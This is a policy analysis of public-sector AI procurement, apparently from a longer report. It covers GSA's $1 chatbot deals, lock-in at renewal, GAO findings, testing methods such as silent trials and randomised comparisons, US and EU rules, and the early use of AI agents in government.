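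On August 6, GSA (2025) announced the first offer, a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later it announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude and opened that offer to Congress and the courts also. Google then offered Gemini for $0.47, and in September GSA added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, at $0.42 for 18 months. Agencies could order the assistants from GSA's catalogue of pre-approved products instead of running their own competitions.

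### Savings, orders and access

A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). By September, GSA (2026) said roughly 3.5 million employees had access. It also claimed savings of about $1.4 billion from the AI agreements, out of $1.68 billion for OneGov as a whole.

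These numbers don't show whether anyone's work improved. An order can cover a large department or a small office, and employees have access even if they never open the program. OpenAI has blurred the difference between access and use. In August its spokesperson referred to over a million government users, but in September the company said over a million government employees had access, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

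GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies several companies' models in one place. GSA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they chose to pay for USAi by usage because they didn't expect most employees to use it extensively. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) presents this as a sensible way to save money, and it is. But the expectation of light use also means that counting everyone with access exaggerates the programme's effect.

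The savings claim works out at about $400 per employee. GSA didn't explain the calculation in its announcement, but it presumably compared the promotional price with the normal cost of the licences. On that basis, an agency with 10,000 staff would report saving $4 million. If it would otherwise have bought licences only for the 1,500 employees who needed an assistant, it saved $600,000. If it would have bought none, it saved nothing, and any benefit depends on what the staff did with the tool. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, suggested a similar test in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, saying that a deal is good only if the buyer needs the product and pays less than they were willing to.

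Some OneGov deals probably pass that test. The Department of Transportation signed a five-year, $89 million contract for Google's office software, and executives at Google and its reseller said the OneGov discount had made it possible. A department with more than 50,000 workers needs email and document software, so a discount on it reduces a bill the department would have paid anyway.

The headline savings totals deserve more suspicion. Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) noted that GSA often put "up to" before a discount, and that only agencies with Microsoft's G5 licence could get the advertised savings of up to $3.1 billion from the Microsoft agreement. The columnist asked for contract numbers and copies of the agreements but received neither. A year later, GSA's savings total for all of OneGov was a little over half of that Microsoft figure, although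 the Microsoft agreement still had time to run.

GSA's September 2026 announcement gives no figures for hours saved, errors avoided or people served faster. When FedScoop asked the companies about usage and renewals in August 2026, Google answered with links to examples of how agencies use Gemini. Soon after the first deals, Edwards (2025) warned in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that federal staff often have to correct an AI tool's mistakes on top of their normal work. Some of the 3.5 million people very likely still saved time with the assistants, but without a comparison, an agency can't tell whether the average employee gained an hour a day, five minutes or nothing.

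The promotion gave agencies an unusually good opportunity to test whether the assistants saved time, because the licences cost almost nothing. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. It could instead have drawn lots to decide which offices got it first, then compared how quickly those offices and the ones still waiting handled the same kinds of cases. Everyone would still have had the assistant by spring.

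### Tillipman's argument

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argued in detail against the offers in a March 2026 article. Tillipman compares them to loss leaders, products that a shop sells below cost to attract customers who will spend more later. Tillipman writes that the nominal price makes an AI deal "sound exciting and low risk", while the costs of running and depending on the AI come later.

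Federal purchasing rules define one version of this as "buying-in", in which a company offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss through overpriced changes or follow-on contracts. Low offers are legal, but contracting officers are supposed to keep the company from recovering the loss, for example by agreeing at the start on prices for later years.

The one-dollar offers were almost certainly below cost, since every query costs money to run. Whether the companies planned to recover the loss is less clear, because they may also have wanted publicity or political goodwill. But agencies could see that the offers mostly left out future prices. FedScoop found that Google's reseller told customers they would have to renew at a per-user price, and that the reseller's page for Claude gave no renewal terms. Ask Sage, which sells AI to government, challenged the deals partly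 on this ground in a formal protest, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*.

Tillipman argues that during a promotion, employees store projects in the assistant, build it into their routines and stop practising the old way of working. Tillipman accepts that the deals may not tie an agency to one product technically, since an employee can put the same question to any chatbot, but argues that employees come to depend on the assistant out of habit. Tillipman admitted to the same dependence, telling a webinar that having to destroy a Claude account full of projects would be cause to weep. Withdrawing the assistants could also push staff towards personal accounts. In a Thomson Reuters study from July 2026, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved.

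Once employees are used to an assistant, the agency has less leverage when it negotiates a renewal. Suppose a rival sells an equally good assistant for $200 per employee per year, and switching would cost $150 per employee in retraining and lost time. Before the promotion, the company offering it couldn't charge more than $200. Afterwards it can charge up to $350 for a one-year contract before switching would save the agency money. With a three-year contract, the agency can spread the switching cost over three years, so the limit falls to $250 a year. Tillipman writes that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", and so wants agencies, before staff start using the tool, to secure later prices and the right to leave.

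Microsoft did something similar in the early 2020s, when it offered federal agencies a free security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks. ProPublica found that once agencies had installed it, switching to a competitor was so cumbersome that they had little choice but to pay for the higher subscription. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan had succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only goal had been to answer an urgent government request for better security.

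### The case for a cheap trial

Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA made the AI deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that a contract under the normal rules can take two years to award, and AI models change a lot in that time. A GSA official compared today's market to search engines in the early 2000s, when a buyer could have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it. Short, cheap deals with four competing companies are a reasonable way to avoid that mistake.

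The trial also produced information about demand. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the companies to base renewal prices on actual usage and to show agencies their calculations. This would help an agency predict its bill, but heavy use doesn't prove that a tool saves time, and users' own impressions are unreliable, as they were in Manchester.

Lawrence Hale of GSA said in early 2026 that the agency would look at demand, performance and market conditions before deciding what should follow the offers. When GSA announced the first new agreement in September, it cited agencies' growing use of AI in their regular work and published nothing about performance.

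### After September 30, 2026

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on September 30. OpenAI's ended on schedule, and GSA replaced it with a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay for what they use. The other companies' offers lasted longer.

| Assistant | End of the promotional price | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage prices until December 31, 2028 |
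| Claude | October 31, 2026, after an extension | 40% off usage prices |
| Gemini | February 28, 2027, after two extensions | $0.47 per agency |
| Grok | March 2027 | $0.42 per agency |

Will reported the extensions in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026) and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). Gemini's second extension appeared on a government website two days after the offer had expired.

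The new agreements charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model processes or generates. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's agreement requires a minimum purchase, and OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. These terms are better than Tillipman's argument might suggest, because an agency can reduce its use at any time and no longer pays for employees who never log in. State, local and tribal governments can also use the OpenAI agreement.

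But the bill is now hard to predict. Suppose 10,000 employees each use $10 of tokens a month at list prices. With a 50% discount, the agency pays $600,000 a year. If a tenth of them start using 20 times as much, the bill rises to $1.74 million, even though the other 9,000 use the same amount as before. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites warnings to companies about this from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. Because the discount is a percentage, the bill also rises if list prices do.

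HHS is the clearest example so far of an agency that found it hard to give up a $1 assistant. On October 19, 2026, with the $1 offer for Claude about to end, it gave notice that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition to keep the service running. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Tillipman told Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, that the notice looked like an admission of dependence and that the department seemed to be describing fairly general chatbot services. HHS had already used a competing product, as the first agency to take up OpenAI's $1 offer.

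In the department's defence, the contract is meant to be temporary. HHS plans to choose several suppliers by competition, and cutting off its staff in the meantime would have been disruptive. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had also shown that it could change suppliers. Earlier in 2026 it began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. It did so because the Trump administration had banned Anthropic's products across the government during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, not because Gemini was cheaper or better.

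According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), GSA also issued a long-awaited contract clause for AI purchases around the end of September. In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) argued that an earlier draft addressed real gaps, including weak rights to leave a contract and too little authority to test products, but packed too many other demands into one clause.

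### The Government Accountability Office review

Cheap offers make it easy to skip testing, but agencies also struggled to test AI when they paid full price. In an April 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements, nearly all from before OneGov. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they illustrate possible problems but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

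In some cases, vendors added AI that the agency had not requested. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot that met no stated requirement. An agency can get new features quickly this way, but it may have no contract terms for the AI. GAO warns that this raises the risk of unexpected costs and of a model that becomes less reliable over time.

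The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) knew it wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing damage from future disasters. Officials couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they ordered the tool through GSA's catalogue, the route agencies later used for the one-dollar assistants. Under the existing terms, they couldn't require the vendor to test and improve the planning features after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, similarly objected to OneGov, arguing that a contract written for the whole government can't specify what one agency needs the product to do.

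Officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting technical experts. At the VA, the team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to decide how to score competing bids because it lacked people who understood the technology. An agency in that position can hardly set an acceptance threshold, the minimum performance it will accept. Officials also had difficulty deciding how to test AI, and NIST staff said no universal tests exist yet because the products vary so much.

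Two purchases went better. Maven, a military programme that analyses images to find possible targets, began without clear requirements, and its officials learned that they couldn't hold vendors to account. They later gave several companies small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. The Army asked about AI targeting for a new combat vehicle and refused the proposals it received, which were around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It could refuse easily because it learned the price before any crew relied on the system, which is the order Tillipman recommends.

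GAO's formal recommendations were about recording lessons from buying AI, which none of the four agencies required staff to do. The VA, for example, had tried SoKat, software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped SoKat in January 2023, before full use, because the software didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The comparison was useful, and the VA has several other AI projects for suicide prevention, but nobody wrote the lessons down.

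FEMA staff also found that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They expected it to make more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of this, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. All four agencies agreed to start collecting such lessons, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, planned to update its guidance by July 2026. By then FEMA had also retired the damage model.

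## Which checks before purchase would have caught these failures

An agency can run eight checks on an AI tool, starting with a quick question when an employee first requests it and ending with a review of its results before each renewal. The early checks take a few hours and some of the later ones take months, so only the riskier tools need all eight.

### Review by use instead of price

A city that scrutinizes purchases according to their price will barely look at a free face-search app. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, advise cities to review every AI tool instead, including free ones. One city they interviewed lets employees tick a box for AI in its purchasing software, which then sends the request to a trained reviewer. In another, employees need the IT department's approval before they use any AI tool for work, unless it is on the department's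 list of cleared tools.

The reviewer then decides how much attention the tool needs. The GovAI Coalition's handbook suggests asking how badly the tool could hurt someone and whether that person could opt out. A grammar checker would pass at once, while software that helps decide who gets a benefit would get a full review. San José works this way, and *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that it does so without a separate budget.

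Requiring a review of any AI tool an agency uses, even one it didn't buy, would have caught the software that Palantir donated to New Orleans, the Illinois deal that officials had labelled a grant, and Clearview's free trials, or at least the ones that officers disclosed. A rule isn't enough, since police in Alameda seem to have kept using Clearview after the city banned it. One city sent its staff an anonymous survey about the AI tools they already used. A review would not have stopped MiDAS, which cost over $40 million and got plenty of attention, because it only guarantees that somebody asks questions.

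### A written problem and an acceptance threshold

The agency should next write down the problem it wants to solve. Barter and Adams, who tested Draft One in Manchester, recommend in Police Chief Magazine targeting, testing and tracking, a method the criminologist Lawrence Sherman devised for policing in general. Targeting means saying what the problem is, how big it is, what data show that it exists and whether technology could realistically help. Their example is gunshot detection. Research suggests it won't do much to reduce killings, but it may alert police sooner and help them recover evidence, so a city has to know which of these it wants.

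This costs a few meetings. San Francisco's police, for example, knew to ask PredPol about homicides.

The agency should also set its acceptance threshold using the right measure. MiDAS would have passed any threshold for money collected, but it would have failed one that required nine in ten fraud findings to hold up when someone checked them against the original documents.

A study of children's services in England illustrates why evaluators should set the threshold for success before they see the results. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, built models for four local authorities using three to seven years of their records. The models predicted outcomes such as whether a child would go into care within a year of an assessment. The researchers decided beforehand to count a model as successful if its average precision exceeded 0.65. Average precision runs from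 0 to 1 and summarises what share of a model's flags are right as it works down its list from the riskiest case. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021), none of the 24 models passed. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* adds that on average they missed four in five of the children at risk, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong.

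Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.65 on another common measure, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child at risk above one who isn't. The researchers thought this measure too generous. Seven of the eight outcomes happened in only 2% to 7% of cases, so a model could score well just by recognising the many children who weren't at risk. If the researchers had waited for the results before choosing a measure, they could have picked this one and announced ten successes.

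Performance measures are also easy to confuse. The University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, a summary of a talk by one of the researchers, gives the threshold as 65% accuracy. A model that never flagged anyone would have been at least 83% accurate on every outcome.

The models that failed the threshold might still have been useful. If an outcome happens in 5% of cases, flags that are right 40% of the time are right eight times as often as random picks, which might be good enough for choosing the files a supervisor should reread. Shafiq, in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes*, replied that results depend on the range of data and on how carefully people prepare it. Shafiq runs Xantura, which had supplied a similar tool to the London borough of Hackney. Hackney dropped the tool in 2019 because it hadn't brought the expected benefits. Shafiq may still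 be right about the data, and a council could find out by setting a threshold and then testing Xantura's model against it on the council's own records.

### Vendor disclosure

Before testing anything, the agency can ask the vendor for its evidence. This takes little effort but often yields little evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues found no performance results in 21 of 39 completed GovAI questionnaires. They also scored the forms on other topics. Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 forms getting the top score, but 22 forms got the lowest score on training data. None of the vendors that gave results had used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't easily compare products. One vendor promised a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", much like Axon's claim for Draft One.

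Vendors have reasons to be vague besides their worries about competitors and legal exposure. Many build on another company's language model, so they don't know what data went into it. They also can't disclose an error rate that nobody has measured. Eckerd couldn't know how often its scores would be right in Illinois before anyone tested them on Illinois children.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone, but an agency can follow up on a vague answer. One vendor, asked on the form about conditions in which its tool does badly, answered that results "totally depend on the use case". An agency could reply by describing its own use and asking for a figure. Written questions may also prompt vendors to give warnings earlier, such as the one PredPol gave Elgin's police only after they had signed up.

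### Testing on the agency's own past cases

The agency can then run the tool on old cases whose outcomes it knows. It gives the tool only the information that staff had at the time, then counts the correct flags, the false positives and the missed cases. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), which is not binding on English local authorities, recommends local testing even for tools bought off the shelf, with separate results for different groups of people. The outcomes are often already in the agency's records. If somebody has to read the files to find them, 400 files at half an hour each would take one person about five weeks.

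Illinois and Plainfield could both have run this check before signing. Michigan could also have done so by applying its rules to claims that judges had already decided. The false positives would have included people who had lost a job partway through a quarter.

The check would have caught only some of the problems with other tools. It would have measured how often Clearview's app found the right person, but it couldn't have shown that detectives would misread a match, as they did with Angela Lipps. A department could run Draft One on old recordings and count its errors, but that wouldn't show whether the tool saves time.

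A model can make poor predictions if its training cases don't resemble the new ones. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than its caseworkers got. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many people. An agency can reduce this risk by adding to the training data a random sample of cases that nobody had thought suspicious.

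### Silent trials

A silent trial, like the one in Kent, avoids the problem of unrepresentative old cases by using live ones. It takes more time and work than a test on old records, because the agency has to wait for new cases and then check them.

Amsterdam did something close to this. Smart Check scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city corrected this by changing the weight given to different groups' past cases in training. Afterwards the gap between nationalities nearly vanished, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. *Researchworthiness*, the city's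 public description of Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, presented it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model's flags could lead to real investigations. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the project.

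The pilot served its purpose. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm, which is less than a quarter of the €2.4 million it had hoped to save every year. But Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says instead that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse is right, the city could have got a better comparison by hiding the model's flags from caseworkers and letting them screen applications as usual.

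A trial can also be too short to find a rare failure. Suppose a tool fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, for all but the smallest trials,

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 cases without a failure, the true failure rate may therefore still be about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. An agency that used such a tool to write 10,000 letters a year could send out 500 bad ones after a perfect trial. It would need 300 clean cases to bring the limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Even then, the trial cases have to be a fair sample of the cases to come, which the ones in a vendor's demonstration are not.

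A silent trial would have caught PredPol's failure in Plainfield, where one happened by accident. It would also have caught MiDAS's failure after a check of just 20 findings. In Illinois, a year's trial couldn't have settled whether the scores predicted deaths, because deaths are so rare, but officials would have seen thousands of scores of 90% or more before any caseworker did. A silent trial is no use for Draft One and office assistants, since nobody can save time with a tool whose output they never see.

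### Randomised comparisons

An agency can find out whether a tool helps the people who use it by running a randomised comparison, as Manchester did cheaply with Draft One.

Barter and Adams have turned the approach into seven steps for other police departments. A department defines the problem and the outcome it wants to change, chooses one group to use the tool and another to carry on as usual, and makes sure the two are similar. It then plans what data to collect, collects and analyses them, and interprets and writes up the results. Finally, it decides whether to proceed, adjust, stall or scrap. Barter and Adams also insist on keeping the definition of success fixed, because changing it partway "converts evaluation into rationalization".

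They don't offer a study of whether departments that follow the method end up with better tools, so the case for it rests on the results of individual trials. Some of those results favour the technology. A large urban agency had fewer negative encounters with the public, and a rural sheriff's office had more positive ones, when they combined AI review of body-camera footage with officers' self-assessment or a supervisor's input.

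*Policing's Information Problem*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes a 1970s experiment in which Kansas City compared an area without preventive patrols, an area with the usual number and one with two or three times as many. The experiment found no significant differences in crime and no real change in residents' fear of it. Critics have sharply challenged its methods, but a city that can withhold something as basic as patrols for a test can do the same with new software. The article also criticizes studies of policing for usually counting crimes and ignoring the harm to people whom police stop. A test of crime forecasts should therefore count stops and arrests as well, as Jabri's did.

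A randomised comparison would have shown that Draft One didn't save time, and it could still show whether the one-dollar assistants do better. It doesn't work for very rare outcomes. If a county averages three child deaths in three years, splitting the children into two equal groups leaves 1.5 expected deaths in each. A comparison can also make a harmful tool look good if the agency measures the wrong thing, such as the money that MiDAS brought in.

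### Contract rights and renewal

Testing is much easier if the contract allows it, and most contracts include little about it. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as the right to audit, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability.

An agency should get four rights in writing before it signs:

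- To test the tool on its own cases, before and after purchase, and to bring in outside testers.
- To publish the results. Alhambra's contract with PredPol required testimonials instead, and New York fought to keep its comparison of three vendors secret.
- To audit the tool, which includes seeing records such as Draft One's first drafts and hearing about new AI features before the vendor adds them. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to reveal how it allocated benefits because the formula was supposedly a vendor's trade secret.
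- To leave, with later prices agreed at the start and data in a form that the agency can take with it.

These rights take time to negotiate and may raise the price. They don't find errors by themselves, but they would have helped agencies that took the one-dollar assistants without knowing what renewal would cost.

The final check comes when the contract is about to renew. Kim and Kesari's rule is "no test, no renewal". Barter and Adams call this stage tracking and suggest that a department regularly ask how often staff use the tool, in how many cases it changes a result, whether courts accept it, whether staff follow the policy on it and what complaints have come in. Police software is now usually sold by subscription, often with automatic renewal, so they also advise keeping a list of renewal dates with a warning months ahead. With such a list, Fort Wayne might have asked what it was getting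 from its Clearview subscription.

Checking a tool at renewal is too late if it does harm quickly. MiDAS made about 40,000 automatic fraud findings in 22 months, while state AI contracts in one dataset that Kim and Kesari cite last seven years on average.

The table gives a judgement of whether each check, done properly, would have exposed the main failure in each case.

| Check | Clearview AI | PredPol | Rapid Safety Feedback | MiDAS | Draft One | One-dollar assistants |
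|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by use | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Written problem and threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Vendor disclosure | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Test on past cases | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Silent trial | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Randomised comparison | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
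| Contract rights | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Renewal based on results | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The threshold is rated "partly" for every failure because it has no effect until someone runs a test. An agency limited to three checks could still have caught all six failures by reviewing every tool according to its use, using past cases to test the tools that flag people or places, and running a randomised comparison of the tools sold as saving time.

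### What US and European rules require

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI. They bind federal agencies, not states or cities.

M-25-21, the memorandum on using AI, has strict rules only for high-impact AI, which ML Strategies (2025) describes as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, access to housing, credit or public programmes, and health and safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact and keep monitoring it, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. They had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop using AI that doesn't comply. But the memorandum lets each agency decide how well a tool has to perform.

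An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical operations, and the agency must publish the waiver. A pilot can also be exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable (Winston & Strawn, 2025). Exempting pilots makes some sense because agencies need them to gather evidence, but pilots can also hurt people. In Amsterdam, wrongly flagged applicants faced investigators who could ask for their bank records or visit their homes.

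M-25-22 covers buying AI and applies to competitions that opened from about October 2025. It requires agencies to address data rights and vendor lock-in in their contracts, and encourages them to test competing products where they can. IAPP noted that much of the two memoranda resembles the Biden-era rules they replaced.

Of the six cases, the memoranda mainly affect the one-dollar assistants and federal users of Clearview such as ICE. An assistant that only drafts emails isn't high-impact, so M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to test it before use. The requirement applies if staff start relying on the assistant's summaries to decide benefit claims.

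The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers public agencies at every level and the companies that sell to them. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, including the use of AI to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. For high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits or has to repay them, the maker must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. A public agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, then assign trained staff to oversee the system and monitor it. The Act puts most of the duty to test on the maker, whose tests may not match the agency's own cases.

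The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so an agency should check which date applies to its purchase. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a system like MiDAS might fall outside it.

### Objections to testing

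Testing a good tool delays its benefits. How much this matters depends on how confident the agency is that the tool works. Suppose a tool costs $120,000 a year on a three-year contract and, if it works, brings $240,000 of benefits a year. An agency that gives it a 50% chance of working expects to gain nothing by buying immediately, since it is equally likely to gain or lose $360,000. If it first spends three months and $20,000 on a reliable test, and buys only if the tool passes, it expects to gain $145,000.

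An agency that was already 95% sure would be about $30,000 better off skipping the test. A vendor's success story shouldn't make anyone that sure, but good results from several similar cities might. The figures also leave out the harm to people the tool wrongly flags, which is a reason to test a child welfare score even when an agency can buy a calendar app without a test.

Caseworkers who know the files can check 100 random flags, so an agency can do this without a data scientist. A small agency may not have one, and even large federal agencies told the Government Accountability Office that they had trouble getting technical experts. Manchester asked researchers to help with its trial, and Barter and Adams say that universities are often easier to approach than police leaders assume.

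Agencies can also share the testing. In the data Kim and Kesari used, more than four in five state AI contracts went through a purchasing cooperative, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. That state could test the tool for everyone, and the others would only have to check it on a sample of their own cases.

Some vendors refuse independent tests. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, writes that Flock, which sells licence-plate readers to police, would not let the security publication IPVM obtain one for testing, although IPVM had tested all its major competitors. Evolv, which sells AI metal detectors, also refused. Evolv had publicised a test by a university lab, but IPVM and the BBC reported that the lab had colluded with the company to hide negative findings. Stanley thinks subscriptions and cloud services make such refusals easier, because the company keeps control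 of the equipment it sells access to.

An agency can count a system's errors without seeing its code, though a vendor may fairly worry that a careless test will mislead people or reveal its methods. A police department with Flock cameras could drive a few cars with known plates past them several hundred times and record how often the system reads the plates correctly. If a vendor wants a contract that forbids such tests, the agency can look for a vendor that allows them.

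A tool can also be accurate and still unfair. In test data, Amsterdam's original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But 40% of its Dutch flags were wrong, compared with 33% of its non-Dutch flags, which looks unfair to the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports explains that when groups differ in how often they have a problem, making one of these measures more equal makes another less equal. The city chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, a political choice that more testing could not have settled.

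A council of benefit recipients and advocates told Amsterdam that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can only establish it after it has happened. Weerts finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

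Dropping a tool doesn't guarantee fairness either. Amsterdam's analysis had found that human caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, yet the city went back to relying on its caseworkers after the pilot. An agency that tests a new tool should also run the same test on its existing process, which Los Angeles failed to do when it rejected AURA.

A tool can work and still be unlawful. Clearview's low error rate on mugshots is irrelevant to whether the company may copy people's photos, and a court or regulator can shut down even a tool that never makes a mistake. Legal advice is cheapest during the review by use, before anyone has spent money on tests.

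## Buying AI agents for government work

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without anyone approving each one. PredPol's software marked squares on a map, and Draft One drafted reports for police officers to sign. An agent handling a benefit claim could look up the claimant's wages, write to the employer and change the payment by itself. Public agencies were trying agents by late 2026, and the checks that suit a score or a draft don't fully cover them.

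### Who is trying agents

In November 2026 Jim Clifford, an official at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), said the agency was piloting an agent for suspected fraud cases. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), other software already flags unusual returns, and the agent would take over the clerical work that follows. It would read and summarise what the taxpayer sends in, build a case and pass it to an employee to decide. Clifford gave no date for deploying it, but said the IRS would extend it to other areas "once it's tested and proven to be successful".

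Leaving the decision to an employee is a big improvement on MiDAS, but the employee will decide from a file the agent put together. If the agent leaves out the page where a taxpayer explains a change of address, the employee may never learn it exists. To measure this problem, the IRS could have staff read the full correspondence in a few hundred randomly chosen cases and count how often they reach a different decision.

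Clifford also described the IRS as 99% accurate at stopping attempted identity-theft refund fraud. That figure covers only fraud attempts, not honest taxpayers whose returns the software flagged by mistake, and the agent will handle their cases too.

Other agencies have said less about their plans. Kelley's *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services was preparing a pilot to learn how employees use more sophisticated AI and what it would take to deploy it across the department. The department could answer both questions without finding out whether anyone's work got better. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes states using AI to process court cases, prescriptions, permits and unemployment claims, the work that MiDAS did in Michigan.

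British public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion in 2025, twice the previous year's spending, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026). That total doesn't separate AI agents from other AI.

The same non-profit has turned its interviews with practitioners into a guide called *Buying AI*. Its example of a successful purchase comes from the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The agency described problems in its contract and left the solutions to the vendor. Open Contracting Partnership's *Case studies* reports that one resulting tool cut the time for drafting an IT request from 15 or 20 minutes to one, and that another, which analyses job categories in contracts, saves $3 million a month. These success stories have no comparison group and don't mention time spent correcting the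 drafts. They may well be true, and a bad draft of an IT request does little harm, but they are much weaker evidence for an agent that changes people's benefits.

Official advice is more cautious than the pilots. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. Read strictly, this rules out using agents on tax fraud cases, even if an employee makes the decision.

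### Thirty steps at 98%

Suppose a benefits agent needs 30 steps to process a claimant's new job, and gets each step right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that it gets the whole case right is

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

Nearly half the cases would contain at least one mistake. To get 90% of cases right, the agent would need to get about 99.65% of its steps right.

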